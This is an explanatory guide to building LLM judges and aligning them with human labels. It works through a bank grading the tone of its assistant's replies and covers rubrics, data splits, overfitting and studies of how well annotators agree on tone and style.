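# Aligning LLM judges with human labels: tuning, overfitting and measuring agreement on tone and style

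## What an LLM judge is and what it means to align one

An LLM judge is a language model that grades text, usually text that another language model wrote. For example, a company with a customer chatbot may want to know how many of the chatbot's replies are accurate, polite, or in keeping with the company's brand. It can pay people to read the replies, or it can send each reply to a second model with a description of a good reply and collect a grade. The second model, together with its prompt and settings, is the judge, and the single quality it grades is the criterion.

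Teams use LLM judges mainly because of cost. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) says that expert graders are the gold standard but are expensive and slow, while older automatic checks, such as searching a reply for an expected string, are cheap but tend to break when the wording changes. A judge handles changes in wording better and is cheap enough to run on every new version of a product, so a team can find faults before its customers do. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same case for running evaluations in general.

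Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran the first systematic test of "LLM-as-a-judge", as the practice is usually called, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had GPT-4 choose the better of two chatbot answers to open-ended questions and compared its choices with those of 58 people, mostly graduate students. With ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. GPT-4's agreement with people fell to about 70% when the two chatbots were close in quality.

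Suppose a bank wants its assistant to sound "warm and plain, not gushing". A string search can't check for this, because a reply can gush in many different ways. The bank decides to build a judge that grades each reply PASS or FAIL for tone.

### The parts of a judge

Google's *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)*, a lesson for web developers, assembles a judge from a model, a few settings, a set of standing instructions and a grading prompt. The bank's first attempt at the text might run like this:

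> You grade replies from a bank's customer assistant. Grade tone only. Ignore whether the facts are right.
>
> PASS: the reply is warm and plain. FAIL: the reply is cold, stiff or gushing.
>
> Example: "We are over the moon that you asked about your overdraft." Reason: this gushes about something the customer may find stressful. Grade: FAIL.
>
> The reply to grade is {reply}. It answers this customer message: {message}.
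>
> Give your reason in one sentence, then write PASS or FAIL.

A program fills in the two blanks and sends the completed prompt to the model, once per reply. The prompt's structure is much the same whatever the task. *JudgeMoE* (2026), a paper on combining scores from judges, used one template for summaries, dialogue, reasoning and translation. It contains a role and a criterion, the source or conversation, the output to grade, sometimes a reference answer, and the required score format.

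The second paragraph of the bank's prompt is the rubric, the written rules for what earns each grade, and it probably matters more than anything else in the prompt. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) removed parts of a judge's prompt and measured how well its scores then correlated with human scores (1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, 0 that they are unrelated). GPT-4o's correlation was 0.67 with the full prompt, 0.64 without the reference answer, 0.59 without the rubric and 0.49 without either. The correlation for Llama 3.1, the weaker of the two models tested, fell further, from 0.64 with the full prompt to 0.35 without either. Both models date from 2024, and a current one may depend less on the rubric. But a judge of tone rarely has a reference answer, because many different replies to the same customer could be warm and plain, so the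 rubric alone has to define a good reply. The rubric can still be short, since describing only the top and bottom scores of a five-point scale worked about as well in the study as describing all five.

A rubric also has to specify what the judge should ignore. In Google's lesson, the judge grades company mottos for brand fit. One example in its prompt is a gym that wants to sound aggressive, with the motto "Lift big or be a loser." The right grade is PASS, even though the motto is insulting, because a separate judge with its own prompt covers toxicity. Similarly, the bank's tone judge should PASS a warm, plain reply that quotes the wrong interest rate, and another check should catch the error. By contrast, the sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) asks for one number from 1 to 10 covering helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, so a 6 could mean a clear answer that is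 wrong or a correct one that is hard to follow.

Worked examples in the prompt show the judge how to grade cases that the rubric describes only in general terms. Human graders' comments are the natural source for these examples. hamel.dev's *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, a practitioner's guide, recommends that an expert explain every grade in a critique detailed enough for a new employee to understand, and that the team paste some of those critiques into the judge's prompt.

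Temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's output, is the most disputed setting. Google advises setting it to 0 for most models, so that the same reply gets the same grade every time. Yamauchi and colleagues got better results by leaving the randomness in and averaging five scores (0.67, against 0.64 for a single score with no randomness). These approaches conflict only partly, because averaging helps by allowing scores between the grades on a scale, such as 4.5, and a PASS/FAIL judge has no grade in between. Most of the gain disappeared when the five scores went to a majority vote. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, varied the temperature for two models and found that it made little difference to agreement with people.

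A judge can give the same grades every time and still be wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) ran a judge three times over 300 answers, and 97% of the answers got the identical score out of 100 on all three runs. Those scores correlated at only 0.28 with the average of nine human graders, who agreed with one another almost perfectly. The judge was an old model with 8 billion parameters, so these figures can't be used to predict how a current judge would perform.

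A judge normally outputs a grade and a short written reason, in a fixed format that other software can read. Google has the model write the reason before the grade, and says that this can greatly improve accuracy. Yamauchi and colleagues, however, found that reasoning first made practically no difference when the judge had a clear rubric and a reference answer, though it helped when both were missing. The written reason is still useful because whoever has to fix the judge can read it to see which part of the rubric went wrong.

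### PASS/FAIL, scales and pairs

The bank asked the judge to answer PASS or FAIL. It could instead have asked for a score on a scale, or shown the judge two replies and asked which was better.

Choosing between two outputs suits a team that wants to know whether the new version of its assistant beats the old one, but it doesn't show whether either version is good enough. It also scales poorly, as Zheng and colleagues pointed out, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of systems. Ten systems make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. The order of the two outputs can sway the result too. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 two very similar answers and then swapped them, it chose the same answer both times in only 65% of cases. Their remedy was to run every comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same answer won twice. A careless prompt makes the judgments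 worse. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives the bad example of a prompt that asks whether A or B is better and requests a one-letter answer, without giving criteria or asking for reasons.

Scores on a scale carry more information, and some jobs need them; *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which concerns the grading of students' mathematics, mentions educational feedback and grading against a rubric. But the numbers have no fixed meaning, and even the range of the scale matters. Li and colleagues had twelve graduate students and six models score the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100, with fractions allowed throughout. Agreement between the models' average and the people's average, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.85 on the 0–5 scale, 0.84 on 0–100 and 0.81 on 0–10. These gaps are modest, and the 0–10 scale did best on one of the six sets of items, so the study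 gives more support for testing a scale than for always using 0–5.

hamel.dev would drop scales altogether, at least at the start. Nobody knows what separates a 3 from a 4, the guide argues, and a team that sees an average of 3.4 has no idea what to do about it, whereas a person who must choose between PASS and FAIL has to work out what actually matters. This comes from helping more than 30 companies set up evaluations. Google also recommends two grades, on the ground that both people and models tend to bunch their scores in the middle of a scale or inflate them. Li and colleagues' results don't settle the matter, since they tested no two-way grade.

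A PASS/FAIL label doesn't record how bad a reply is. A reply with one gushing adjective too many gets the same FAIL as one that is dreadful throughout, and only the written reason tells them apart. This is probably acceptable for the bank, because it wants to know what share of replies it would be unhappy to have sent, and a single cutoff is enough to measure that.

### Why the grades need checking

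How well a judge agrees with people depends heavily on what it is grading. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 models with human labels in 20 datasets. It measured agreement on categorical grades with kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. GPT-4o scored 0.84 on one dataset about following instructions but below zero, which is worse than chance, on some about safety, partly because models' built-in safeguards interfered with grading. Every model had low agreement with people on how engaging a text was. The paper recommends validating a judge against human labels for the specific task before using it.

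Judges have improved a lot since then. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), three graduate annotators checked the grades that GPT-5.6-Sol gave to answers testing factual recall. The judge matched them on 90 to 93% of answers, depending on which model had written the answers. We can't assume that judges agree with people this often on every task. People can mostly tell whether an answer contains the required facts by reading it, but they find it harder to agree on tone, so a bank can't rely on these figures for a judge that grades tone.

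Saying that a judge agrees with people is incomplete without saying which people. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) used one judge to score 1,600 summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had each rated separately. The judge's scores correlated at 0.55 with the experts' average and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. Carelessness among the crowdworkers doesn't explain this, because each of them correlated at about 0.62 with the rest of their group. They were consistently rating something different from what the experts rated. Larger versions of the judge agreed more with the experts but no more with the crowdworkers.

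### Aligning the judge, and the danger of overfitting

Aligning a judge means changing it until its grades match human labels. This is much narrower than "AI alignment", which concerns whether a system's goals and conduct fit human values. The narrower sense is almost a technical term. Microsoft's documentation, for example, describes an align() function that adjusts a judge using human feedback. Alignment in this sense is only agreement with the labels, so if the bank's labellers favour replies full of exclamation marks, a well-aligned judge will pass those replies.

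To align a judge, the team runs it on examples that people have already graded, counts how many of its labels match theirs, reads its reasons for the ones it got wrong, then edits the prompt and runs it again. Google's *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* suggests stopping at a target such as 85% of labels matched. The team could also retrain the model itself on the labels, but Google recommends editing the prompt because it is less work, and the bank also edits the prompt.

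Three members of the bank's staff label 300 of the assistant's replies PASS or FAIL for tone. The bank then splits the replies into three sets of 100.

- The tuning set is for revising the judge. The team reads every mistake the judge makes on these 100 replies and rewrites the rubric in response.
- The validation set is for choosing between finished versions. If the team ends up with a short prompt and a long one, it runs both on these 100 replies and keeps the one that matches the staff more often.
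- The held-out set is for measuring. Nobody involved in the tuning looks at these 100 replies until the end, when the team runs the chosen judge on them once and reports the result.

The sets are kept separate because of overfitting, which is when changes improve agreement on the tuning set but not on new examples. Suppose that most of the gushing replies in the tuning set contain exclamation marks, and somebody adds the line "FAIL any reply with an exclamation mark" to the prompt. Agreement on the tuning set goes up, but the judge is no better at assessing tone. It passes a new reply that reads "What a truly wonderful question, and what a joy to be asked it", and fails "Your new card is on its way!", which the staff would have found warm and plain. Google gives the same warning about instructions to avoid particular phrases.

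Labels are expensive, and Google's own lesson does without a validation set. It uses 30 to 50 examples for tuning and a "final exam" of 20 new ones. That works if the team uses the final exam only once. But suppose the bank writes ten versions of its prompt, each of which would match the staff on 80% of replies in the long run. On the same hundred replies, some will score a few points higher by luck, and a team that keeps the top scorer and reports its score will overstate how often the prompt matches the staff. Google's *Datasets*, part of a general course on machine learning (where the tuning set is called the "training set" and the held-out set the "test set"), compares repeated use of one test set to a teacher "teaching to the test". It adds that validation and test sets "wear out" and need fresh examples.

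Separate sets also don't help if the same examples appear in more than one of them. The course describes a spam filter that scored 99% on both its training and test sets because many of the test emails were copies of training emails. A bank's assistant is likely to create the same problem, since many customers ask the same few things and get nearly the same reply. Before splitting its 300 replies, the bank should remove the near-copies, or at least keep each group of them in one set.

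## How far people agree about tone and style

The bank has asked three staff members to label replies for tone, and they won't agree on every reply. If they agree on nearly all of them, they share a standard that a judge can learn, and a judge that differs from them is probably wrong. If they agree on only two replies in three, even a judge that copies one of them perfectly will keep disagreeing with the others, and rewriting the prompt can't fix that.

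Published kappas for agreement between people on tone and style range from slightly below zero to 0.94. Much of that variation seems to come from what people had to decide and how much guidance they had, though the most extreme figures also come from very small samples.

### Grading empathy

The most detailed evidence concerns empathy, which is close to the warmth the bank wants. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) uses 200 text conversations, 50 from each of four datasets, in which one person describes a personal trouble and another tries to help. Each dataset has its own framework, a set of questions for grading the helper, and the four frameworks contain 21 questions in total. Three communication experts, all co-authors of the paper, answered every question on a scale of three, five or seven points, as did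 Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Crowdworkers also graded the conversations, mostly for the earlier studies that produced the datasets.

The measure was weighted kappa, which treats a near miss as partial agreement. In the version used here the penalty grows with the square of the gap, so a 2 against a 4 costs four times as much as a 2 against a 3. Across the 21 questions, the median kappa between two experts was 0.58. Between the experts' middle grade and Gemini's grade it was 0.60, and between the experts' middle grade and the crowd's average it was 0.33. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the crowd, but its own question-by-question results have a median of 0.33.)

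The middle of three experts' grades is easier to match than a single colleague's grade because it smooths out each expert's quirks, so Gemini's 0.60 doesn't mean it grades better than an expert.

The medians also hide large differences between questions.

| What the grader had to decide | Between two experts | Experts and Gemini | Experts and crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much practical advice did the helper give? | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
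| Did the helper try to explore the person's experiences and feelings? | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| How much unsolicited advice did the helper give? | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Would the reply make the person feel understood? | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Did the helper dismiss the person's emotions? | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Did the helper validate the person's emotions? | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Does the reply communicate an understanding of the person's feelings? ("Interpretations") | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
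| Was the reply easy to understand, and did the language seem accurate? | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

Kumar and colleagues attribute the pattern to what a grader can see in a transcript. Advice is visible in the text, as is a question that invites the other person to say more. But whether a reply communicates understanding depends on what the helper meant and how the other person would take it, which the transcript doesn't show.

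I think this is mostly right, but the question about feeling understood doesn't fit it well.

The question asks about another person's inner state, yet experts' agreement on it reached 0.60. It is one of nine questions about whether the person would feel validated, accepted, cared for and so on. The experts' answers to eight of the nine overlapped so heavily that they were almost a single grade. Experts may well share an overall impression of warmth without being able to separate its parts, so a bank that split "warm" into five sub-criteria could end up recording the same grade five times.

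The 0.29 for "Interpretations" apparently reflects one expert reading the question in an unusual way. The other two experts agreed with each other at 0.62, but the third agreed with them at only 0.26 and 0.29. That would also explain how Gemini reached 0.59, since the middle of three grades tends to follow the two experts who agree. With three labellers, it is worth checking the agreement between each pair before giving up on a criterion.

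The result for dismissiveness should worry the bank most, because dismissiveness is close to the coldness that its judge is supposed to catch. The experts agreed with each other moderately well, at 0.49, but Gemini's agreement with them was 0.17, and the other two models did no better. The experts therefore had an at least partly shared standard, which the models' ratings did not reflect. All three models are old, and a current one may do better.

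The crowdworkers were more generous than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In 48% of the conversations that the experts found dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought the helper was validating the person's emotions or showing understanding, whereas no two experts disagreed in this way. One helper wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different", which the experts marked as dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everybody has. Four crowdworkers put it in four different categories, one of which was dismissal.

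For six of the questions, the people who had described their troubles also reported how the reply made them feel. Their ratings agreed better with the crowd's (0.33) than with the experts' (0.11), so the crowd was not necessarily wrong. Kumar and colleagues warn that these people and the crowd may look alike only because both were polite and rated everything too high. Even so, matching communication experts and matching the people who receive the replies are different goals for a judge, and a bank that cares how its customers feel shouldn't assume that expert labels reflect those feelings.

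### Genre, register and endorsement

Other studies that report agreement for each criterion find a similar drop on style. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), people gave the same label 91.6% of the time overall, but they agreed substantially less on genre, tone and style than on criteria such as whether a story was complete and followed its prompt. The paper's explanation is that a story's tone can have several reasonable readings. In a brief check of the same kind in *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025), people's agreement ratio was 0.78 on content, 0.64 on style and 0.40 on how useful the text was.

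Yes/no questions don't necessarily help. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, studied what happens when a user tells a model to answer as, say, a cardiologist. Three annotators and an LLM judge graded 100 pairs of responses with checklists, which came to 2,443 pass/fail judgments. The kappas between the judge and the three annotators were:

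- 0.76 to 0.78 on the depth of expert content
- 0.36 to 0.54 on register and genre, meaning whether the language suited the task and audience
- 0.06 to 0.51 on whether the style stayed consistent through the conversation
- 0.77 to 0.83 on whether the response embodied the assigned persona

These figures compare people with a judge, but Ji and colleagues add that people also agreed weakly with each other on register and consistency of style. So the judge wasn't the only problem, and splitting style into small yes/no items wasn't enough to produce agreement. The figure for persona was high even though persona is also a matter of style. Ji and colleagues suggest that the assigned persona gave everyone something definite to compare the response with.

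Warm language can also make it hard to tell what a reply is doing. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) graded emotional support on three qualities: comforting the user ("Soothe"), offering another way to see the situation ("Reframe"), and agreeing with the user about who or what is to blame ("Endorse"). Two clinically trained annotators graded 60 responses and reached kappas of 0.80 on Soothe, 0.69 on Reframe and 0.40 on Endorse. The Endorse figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.64.

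Ninety-four members of the public also graded responses, and their reliability on Endorse was only 0.08. By majority vote, they missed 12 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both trained annotators had marked. Labellers could easily miss endorsement in the bank assistant's replies too. "I'm sorry, that sounds frustrating" and "You're right, we treated you unfairly" are both warm, and a labeller thinking about tone may not notice that the second admits fault.

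### Why one study found near-perfect agreement

*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict all of this. Six graduate students compared pairs of answers to programming questions and chose the one that better suited a particular user. They agreed with each other on "tone/style fit" at a kappa of 0.94, well above their agreement on any of the other six qualities.

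Every comparison came with a profile of the user, either a novice who wanted clear, detailed explanations or an advanced developer who wanted short, technical ones, so the students weren't relying on their own taste. The profile gave them the same kind of reference point as an assigned persona, which probably helped. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because the students had the same profiles when they graded clarity, where they agreed at 0.20, and the mental effort an answer demanded, where they agreed at 0.01. The study also included prompts rewritten to spell out the user's preferences, and on those the same students, with the same profiles, agreed about tone at −0.10, slightly worse than chance.

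The choice of items may have raised the 0.94. Before showing the answer pairs to the students, Itzhak and colleagues ran three LLM judges over them and discarded pairs with very long answers and pairs where the judges didn't agree enough about the winner. That would have removed many close calls. This filtering doesn't explain the collapse on the rewritten prompts, because those pairs were filtered the same way. A more likely reason is that the rewritten prompts told both models what the user wanted, so the two answers differed less in tone. The rewritten prompts were also longer, and some students admitted to skimming.

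Both figures come from a very small study. Each student did 12 comparisons, and the 15 possible pairs of students had only 35 judgments in common on the original prompts, or two or three per pair, and 24 on the rewritten ones, or one or two per pair. Itzhak and colleagues call the results on rewritten prompts inconclusive, and the 0.94 should be treated with similar caution. Still, describing the reader takes little effort. The bank could add a line to its rubric saying that the customer is busy, may be worried about money and doesn't know banking terms, and then see whether its labellers agree more.

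### Vague rubrics, careless labels and taste

Two labellers may disagree about a reply because they understood the rubric differently, because one of them didn't read the reply properly, or because they like different things. A better rubric mainly fixes misunderstandings of the rubric.

Some of the low figures above probably come from vague questions. The fluency question in the empathy study covers both whether the reply was easy to understand and whether its language seemed accurate, so a grader has to guess how to score a clear reply full of language mistakes. The bank's "not gushing" is also vague, since one labeller may count a single exclamation mark as gushing and another may require at least three superlatives.

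People can agree much more when the question is narrow. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests AI systems for undesirable behaviour, annotators checked each response against one named violation from a rubric. Pairs of annotators agreed at a kappa of 0.76 over 90 comparisons, with individual pairs ranging from 0.63 to 0.93.

Training helps for the same reason. The experts in the empathy study had only a brief overview of each framework, whereas communication researchers normally practise together and revise their coding rules until they agree well enough. Kumar and colleagues therefore treat their figures for expert agreement as a lower bound. They mention another framework for grading support, on which trained annotators reached 0.73 on Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure related to kappa.

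*Through the Judge's Eyes* (2025) tests whether a rewritten rubric is clearer by giving the old and new versions to several independent raters and checking whether they agree more with each other when they use the new one. The raters are LLMs, which makes the test cheap. But models tend to agree with each other more than they agree with people, so the bank should also try the new version on its staff.

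Careless labelling needs a different remedy, and a longer rubric can make it worse. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work which found that detailed guidelines don't make crowdworkers more reliable, because people doing small paid tasks tend not to read them. Shortening the items, asking about fewer criteria at a time and checking some of the work are more promising.

Information outside the text can also bias labellers. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) asked 556 readers which of two passages better matched a given literary style. One passage came from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one anecdote in ninety-nine styles, and GPT-4 wrote the other. Without author labels, readers chose GPT-4's version 55% of the time. This fell to 48% with correct labels and rose to 62% with swapped labels, though the passages were the same throughout. Hiding the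 author prevents this bias better than any wording of the rubric would.

Labellers can differ in taste even when they have all understood the rubric and read the reply. For example, one might find "Your new card is on its way!" cheerful and another might find it childish. The crowdworkers in Narayanan's study consistently rated something other than what the experts rated, perhaps because their tastes differed or because they understood the task differently.

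A rubric can require labellers to set aside their own taste. The bank is entitled to decide how it wants to sound, and if it writes "one exclamation mark is fine", a labeller who dislikes exclamation marks can still apply the rule. Agreement will go up, and the judge can be tuned to a definite standard. But the labels will then record whether a reply follows the house style, and some customers will still find the exclamation mark childish. If the bank doesn't want to set a rule, it can keep the disagreement in its labels and accept that some replies have more than one right grade.

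It is often hard to tell which of these causes explains a disagreement. None of these studies measured how much disagreement each cause produced, and Kumar and colleagues could only speculate about why their crowd and their experts differed. The bank can get a rough idea by mixing some already graded replies into the labellers' work a few weeks later. A labeller who contradicts their own earlier grades was careless or undecided. If two labellers each repeat their grades and still disagree with each other, their written reasons may show why. They may mean different things by "gushing", which the bank can settle with a definition, or they may mean the same thing but mind it to different degrees.

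## Collecting labels and tuning the judge

A judge can't match the bank's standard for tone any better than the labels record it, so much of the work comes before anybody edits a prompt. The whole procedure has seven steps:

1. Collect replies from the assistant, making sure that enough of them are bad and that some are only slightly bad.
2. Draft a short rubric with whoever owns the bank's tone of voice.
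3. Have people label the same replies separately, without seeing a model's grades, and write a reason for each label.
4. Compare the labels, rewrite the rubric where people read it differently, and relabel the replies that the new wording affects.
5. Split the labelled replies into tuning, validation and held-out sets.
6. Turn the rubric into a first prompt and run the judge on the tuning set.
7. Read every reply on which the judge and the labels disagree, revise the judge and run it again, until agreement reaches a target or stops rising.

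Two public guides explain how to collect labels and tune a judge. Google's course for web developers starts with a basic judge and moves on to an expert one in Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*. In hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, Hamel Husain answers the questions that he and Shreya Shankar heard most often while teaching more than 5,000 engineers and product managers. Both guides give rules of thumb without testing them, and their rules differ considerably.

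| | Google's course | hamel.dev |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples | 30–50, plus 15–20 fresh ones for the final test | 100–200 for each kind of failure, with 40–45% of them kept for the final test |
| Balance | about 10 PASSes to 20 FAILs | about equal |
| Labellers | three experts, if the team can get them | one expert |
| Detailed rubric | before labelling | after reading some examples |
| Target | 85% of labels matched, for a basic judge | depends on the cost of missed failures and false alarms |

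### Finding enough bad replies

A random sample from a decent assistant contains few failures. If the bank's assistant gets the tone wrong in 5% of its replies, 300 random replies will include about 15 FAILs, or five in each of the three sets.

*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026) gives an extreme example of this. Five experts graded 30 answers from an assistant that AstraZeneca uses in drug discovery. By majority vote, no answer failed on relevance or clarity of structure, so the study couldn't show whether its judge would catch an irrelevant or badly organised answer.

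Google's remedy is to collect twice as many FAILs as PASSes, because each failure is another chance to find a gap in the rubric. Some failures should be obvious and others subtle. In one of Google's subtle examples, a cosmetic dentist asks for a "bright" website and gets a bright yellow colour scheme, which fits the request but reminds visitors of stained teeth. For the bank, a subtle failure might be a friendly, well-written reply that tells a customer their mortgage application has failed and then ends with "Have a fantastic day!"

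The imbalance can hide a bad judge, though. With 10 PASS and 20 FAIL labels, a judge that fails every reply matches 67% of the labels. A judge that catches all 20 FAILs but also fails four of the ten good replies matches 26 of 30, or 87%, which is above Google's 85% target. In real use, where 95 replies in 100 are good, the same judge would wrongly fail about 38 of those 95. Equal numbers of PASSes and FAILs make the problem easier to see, as do separate rates for failures caught and good replies passed, which hamel.dev recommends tracking.

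hamel.dev suggests starting from random outputs and then searching for more of the failures that turn up. The bank could look at conversations that customers rated badly, or at replies to complaints. It should keep adding some random replies, because a targeted search finds only the kinds of failure that somebody already has in mind.

If the assistant is too new to have many conversations, a model can write the customers' messages. hamel.dev recommends combining a task, a situation and a type of customer, such as "overdraft, missing account number, frustrated", and asking the model for a message that fits. The bank then sends the message to its real assistant and labels the reply. Google also allows a model to write the assistant's replies. That seems riskier for tone, since a model told to write a gushing reply will probably write a caricature, and a judge that catches caricatures may still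 miss the assistant's real failures.

### Writing the rubric while the standard moves

Chrome for Developers advises experts to agree on a strict rubric before they start labeling, so that they judge consistently. hamel.dev warns that people who start from a detailed rubric can focus so much on its items that they miss other problems. It suggests that someone who knows the product first read at least 30 outputs and write free-form notes about whatever looks wrong.

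The main evidence here is a small study, *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), in which nine people who build products with language models used a tool called EvalGen. The tool proposed yes/no criteria and wrote several candidate checks for each, either as code or as a judge prompt. Participants marked outputs good or bad while the tool worked, and it kept the checks that best matched their marks. Participants kept refining their criteria as they graded, even when they had graded some outputs before choosing any criteria, and sometimes changed earlier grades.

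People need criteria to grade, but grading is also how they work out what their criteria are. Shankar and colleagues named this "criteria drift". Some criteria depend on the particular outputs people have seen. For example, a labeller at the bank might pass "I completely understand how you feel" the first time it appears, but decide that it gushes after reading it at the top of 40 replies, several of them about a change of address.

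The study was qualitative, so it didn't measure how many grades people would normally change. The tool dates from 2024, but people will still change their minds when using better models. Husain describes the same thing on hamel.dev at Honeycomb, a software company for which he built a judge of database queries. Phillip Carter, the company's expert, noticed from the judge's written reasons that he had been inconsistent about some edge cases.

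The bank can get most of the benefit of both approaches by drafting a few lines of the rubric, reading some replies, and writing the full rubric before the main round of labelling. If the rubric changes later, the labellers should recheck every affected reply, including those in the held-out set. Otherwise the labels will mix two standards, and the judge will seem wrong on some replies whichever standard it follows.

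### Labelling without seeing the judge's grade

*A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (2026) describes a small round of labelling on feedback given to surgeons during training. The researchers picked 30 pieces of feedback that a model had already scored from 1 to 5. They chose five for each of six qualities, including high, middling and low scores. Two people who knew surgery scored them without seeing the model's scores, then discussed every gap of two or more points. When both had independently given the same score and the model had given a different one, the researchers added the case to the rubric as a new example.

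This last rule is worth copying because a single person's grade may be a mistake. The judge is much more likely to be wrong when it disagrees with a grade that two people gave independently.

Labelling from scratch is slow, so Chrome for Developers offers a shortcut called "Verify only", in which a model drafts the labels and reasons and experts correct them. Databricks' *Align LLM judges with human feedback*, the documentation for a commercial tool, describes a similar procedure in which experts review grades the judge has already given.

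The risk is anchoring, which means staying close to the first answer you see. Suppose the judge is right about 80 replies in 100, and the staff, who read its grades first, correct only half of its 20 mistakes. The labels will then match the judge on 90 replies, so its measured accuracy will be ten points too high. A final test can't reveal the problem if the staff labelled the held-out set in the same way. hamel.dev also warns that early suggestions from a model can bias people, and recommends reading the first 30 outputs without them. Neither guide includes a measurement of the effect.

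A reasonable compromise is to use model-drafted labels only in the tuning set, where a few bad labels do limited harm, and to label the validation and held-out sets blind. Potato, a labelling tool, supports this by hiding the models' answers until people have labelled a sample. Chrome for Developers also suggests having one expert and one model label the same items separately, and treating low agreement as a sign that they read the rubric differently. Using a model as the second labeller saves a person's time, and the expert still sees no drafts.

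### Settling the rubric, with one expert or three

Chrome for Developers sets a minimum kappa of 0.61 for agreement between the experts. If kappa is lower, the team groups the replies the experts disagreed on, reads the experts' reasons, adds rules for those cases and tries again. If kappa is above 0.81, the team checks whether the task is too easy. The team then uses the majority label for each reply.

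This works well when people have understood the rubric differently. In Granqvist and colleagues' study, one expert marked only 1 of 30 answers as falling short of the assistant's intended scope, while another marked 13. They had evidently read that part of the rubric differently, and a majority vote didn't solve the problem because it mostly reflected the more lenient readings.

A kappa of 0.61 may be out of reach for tone. The communication experts in the empathy study had a median of only 0.58, even with credit for near misses. A team that insists on 0.61 may end up writing rules about details such as exclamation marks just to reach it. After any rewrite of the rules, the team should measure kappa on new replies, because people will remember what they decided about the replies they have just discussed.

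hamel.dev avoids most of this by giving one expert the final say. The guide calls this person a "benevolent dictator", and argues that a single decision-maker prevents conflicts and keeps the standard consistent. Chrome for Developers replies, in effect, that the judge will inherit that person's biases. It calls two experts good value, since they reveal disagreements even though they can't break ties, and three the gold standard.

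The choice between one labeler and several depends on whether somebody has the authority to define the criterion. If the bank's head of brand decides how the bank should sound, that person's considered label is correct by definition, and two more opinions add little. But even experts are sometimes inconsistent. Granqvist and colleagues showed their five experts five answers twice, and the experts gave the same grade both times in 82% of cases on average. Chrome for Developers recommends that a lone expert relabel a random 10% of the items a week later.

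A lone expert also can't show whether other people would understand the rubric. The bank could let its head of brand decide the labels while the other two staff members label a share of the replies blind. If they often get a different answer from the same rubric, the judge probably will too. The bank needs labels from customers to learn how customers feel.

### PASS/FAIL or a scale

hamel.dev, which prefers PASS/FAIL, says that two-way labels also make people more consistent. The research is less clear. Li and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people rated language more consistently on fine-grained scales than on coarse or two-way ones. The stronger argument for PASS/FAIL is still that it forces a decision.

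Li and colleagues' own experiment adds a reason to fix the format before labelling starts. They had each model grade the same items on all three scales. The choice of scale barely affected a model's scores for toxicity and sentence similarity, but it mattered much more for the quality of summaries and chatbot answers, especially with weaker models. So a team can't safely collect human scores out of 10, have the judge grade out of 5, and double the judge's scores.

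Tone raises a further problem because a reply can be too cold or too gushing, and the best reply falls between the two. Granqvist and colleagues had a similar criterion, on which an answer could fall below or above its target, and they point out that agreement measures for ordered scales don't suit it. The bank can keep PASS/FAIL and have labellers note whether a failed reply was too cold or too gushing. It can then check whether the judge misses coldness more often than gushing.

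hamel.dev recommends that teams who want to see gradual improvement use several yes/no checks instead of a scale, for instance checking whether each of five expected facts appears in an answer. This suits facts better than tone, because a reply can contain most of the warm phrases on a list and still not be warm.

### From the labels to a first judge

hamel.dev puts 10–20% of the labels aside as examples for the prompt, and divides the rest equally between a "dev" set and a test set. The dev set serves both for revising the judge and for choosing between versions, so it combines the bank's tuning and validation sets. hamel.dev would also like 30 to 50 PASSes and as many FAILs in each of the two large sets. That takes at least 134 labels, more than the guide's own minimum of 100. The bank's three sets of 100 are big enough if about half the replies in each are FAILs.

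The first prompt should contain the labellers' rubric, word for word, and include whatever they saw. If the labellers read the whole conversation but the judge gets only the last reply, it may fail "Yes, that's right." as cold when it was a good answer to a quick question. hamel.dev lists missing context as a common reason why a judge and its labels disagree, but warns against adding everything, since irrelevant material can make a judge worse.

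SkillsMP's *Validate Evaluator*, a set of instructions for AI coding agents, follows much the same procedure. If the judge passes replies that people failed, the team should strengthen the definition of FAIL or add borderline examples. If the judge fails replies that people passed, the team should revise the definition of PASS. If neither change helps, the team can split the criterion or try a stronger model.

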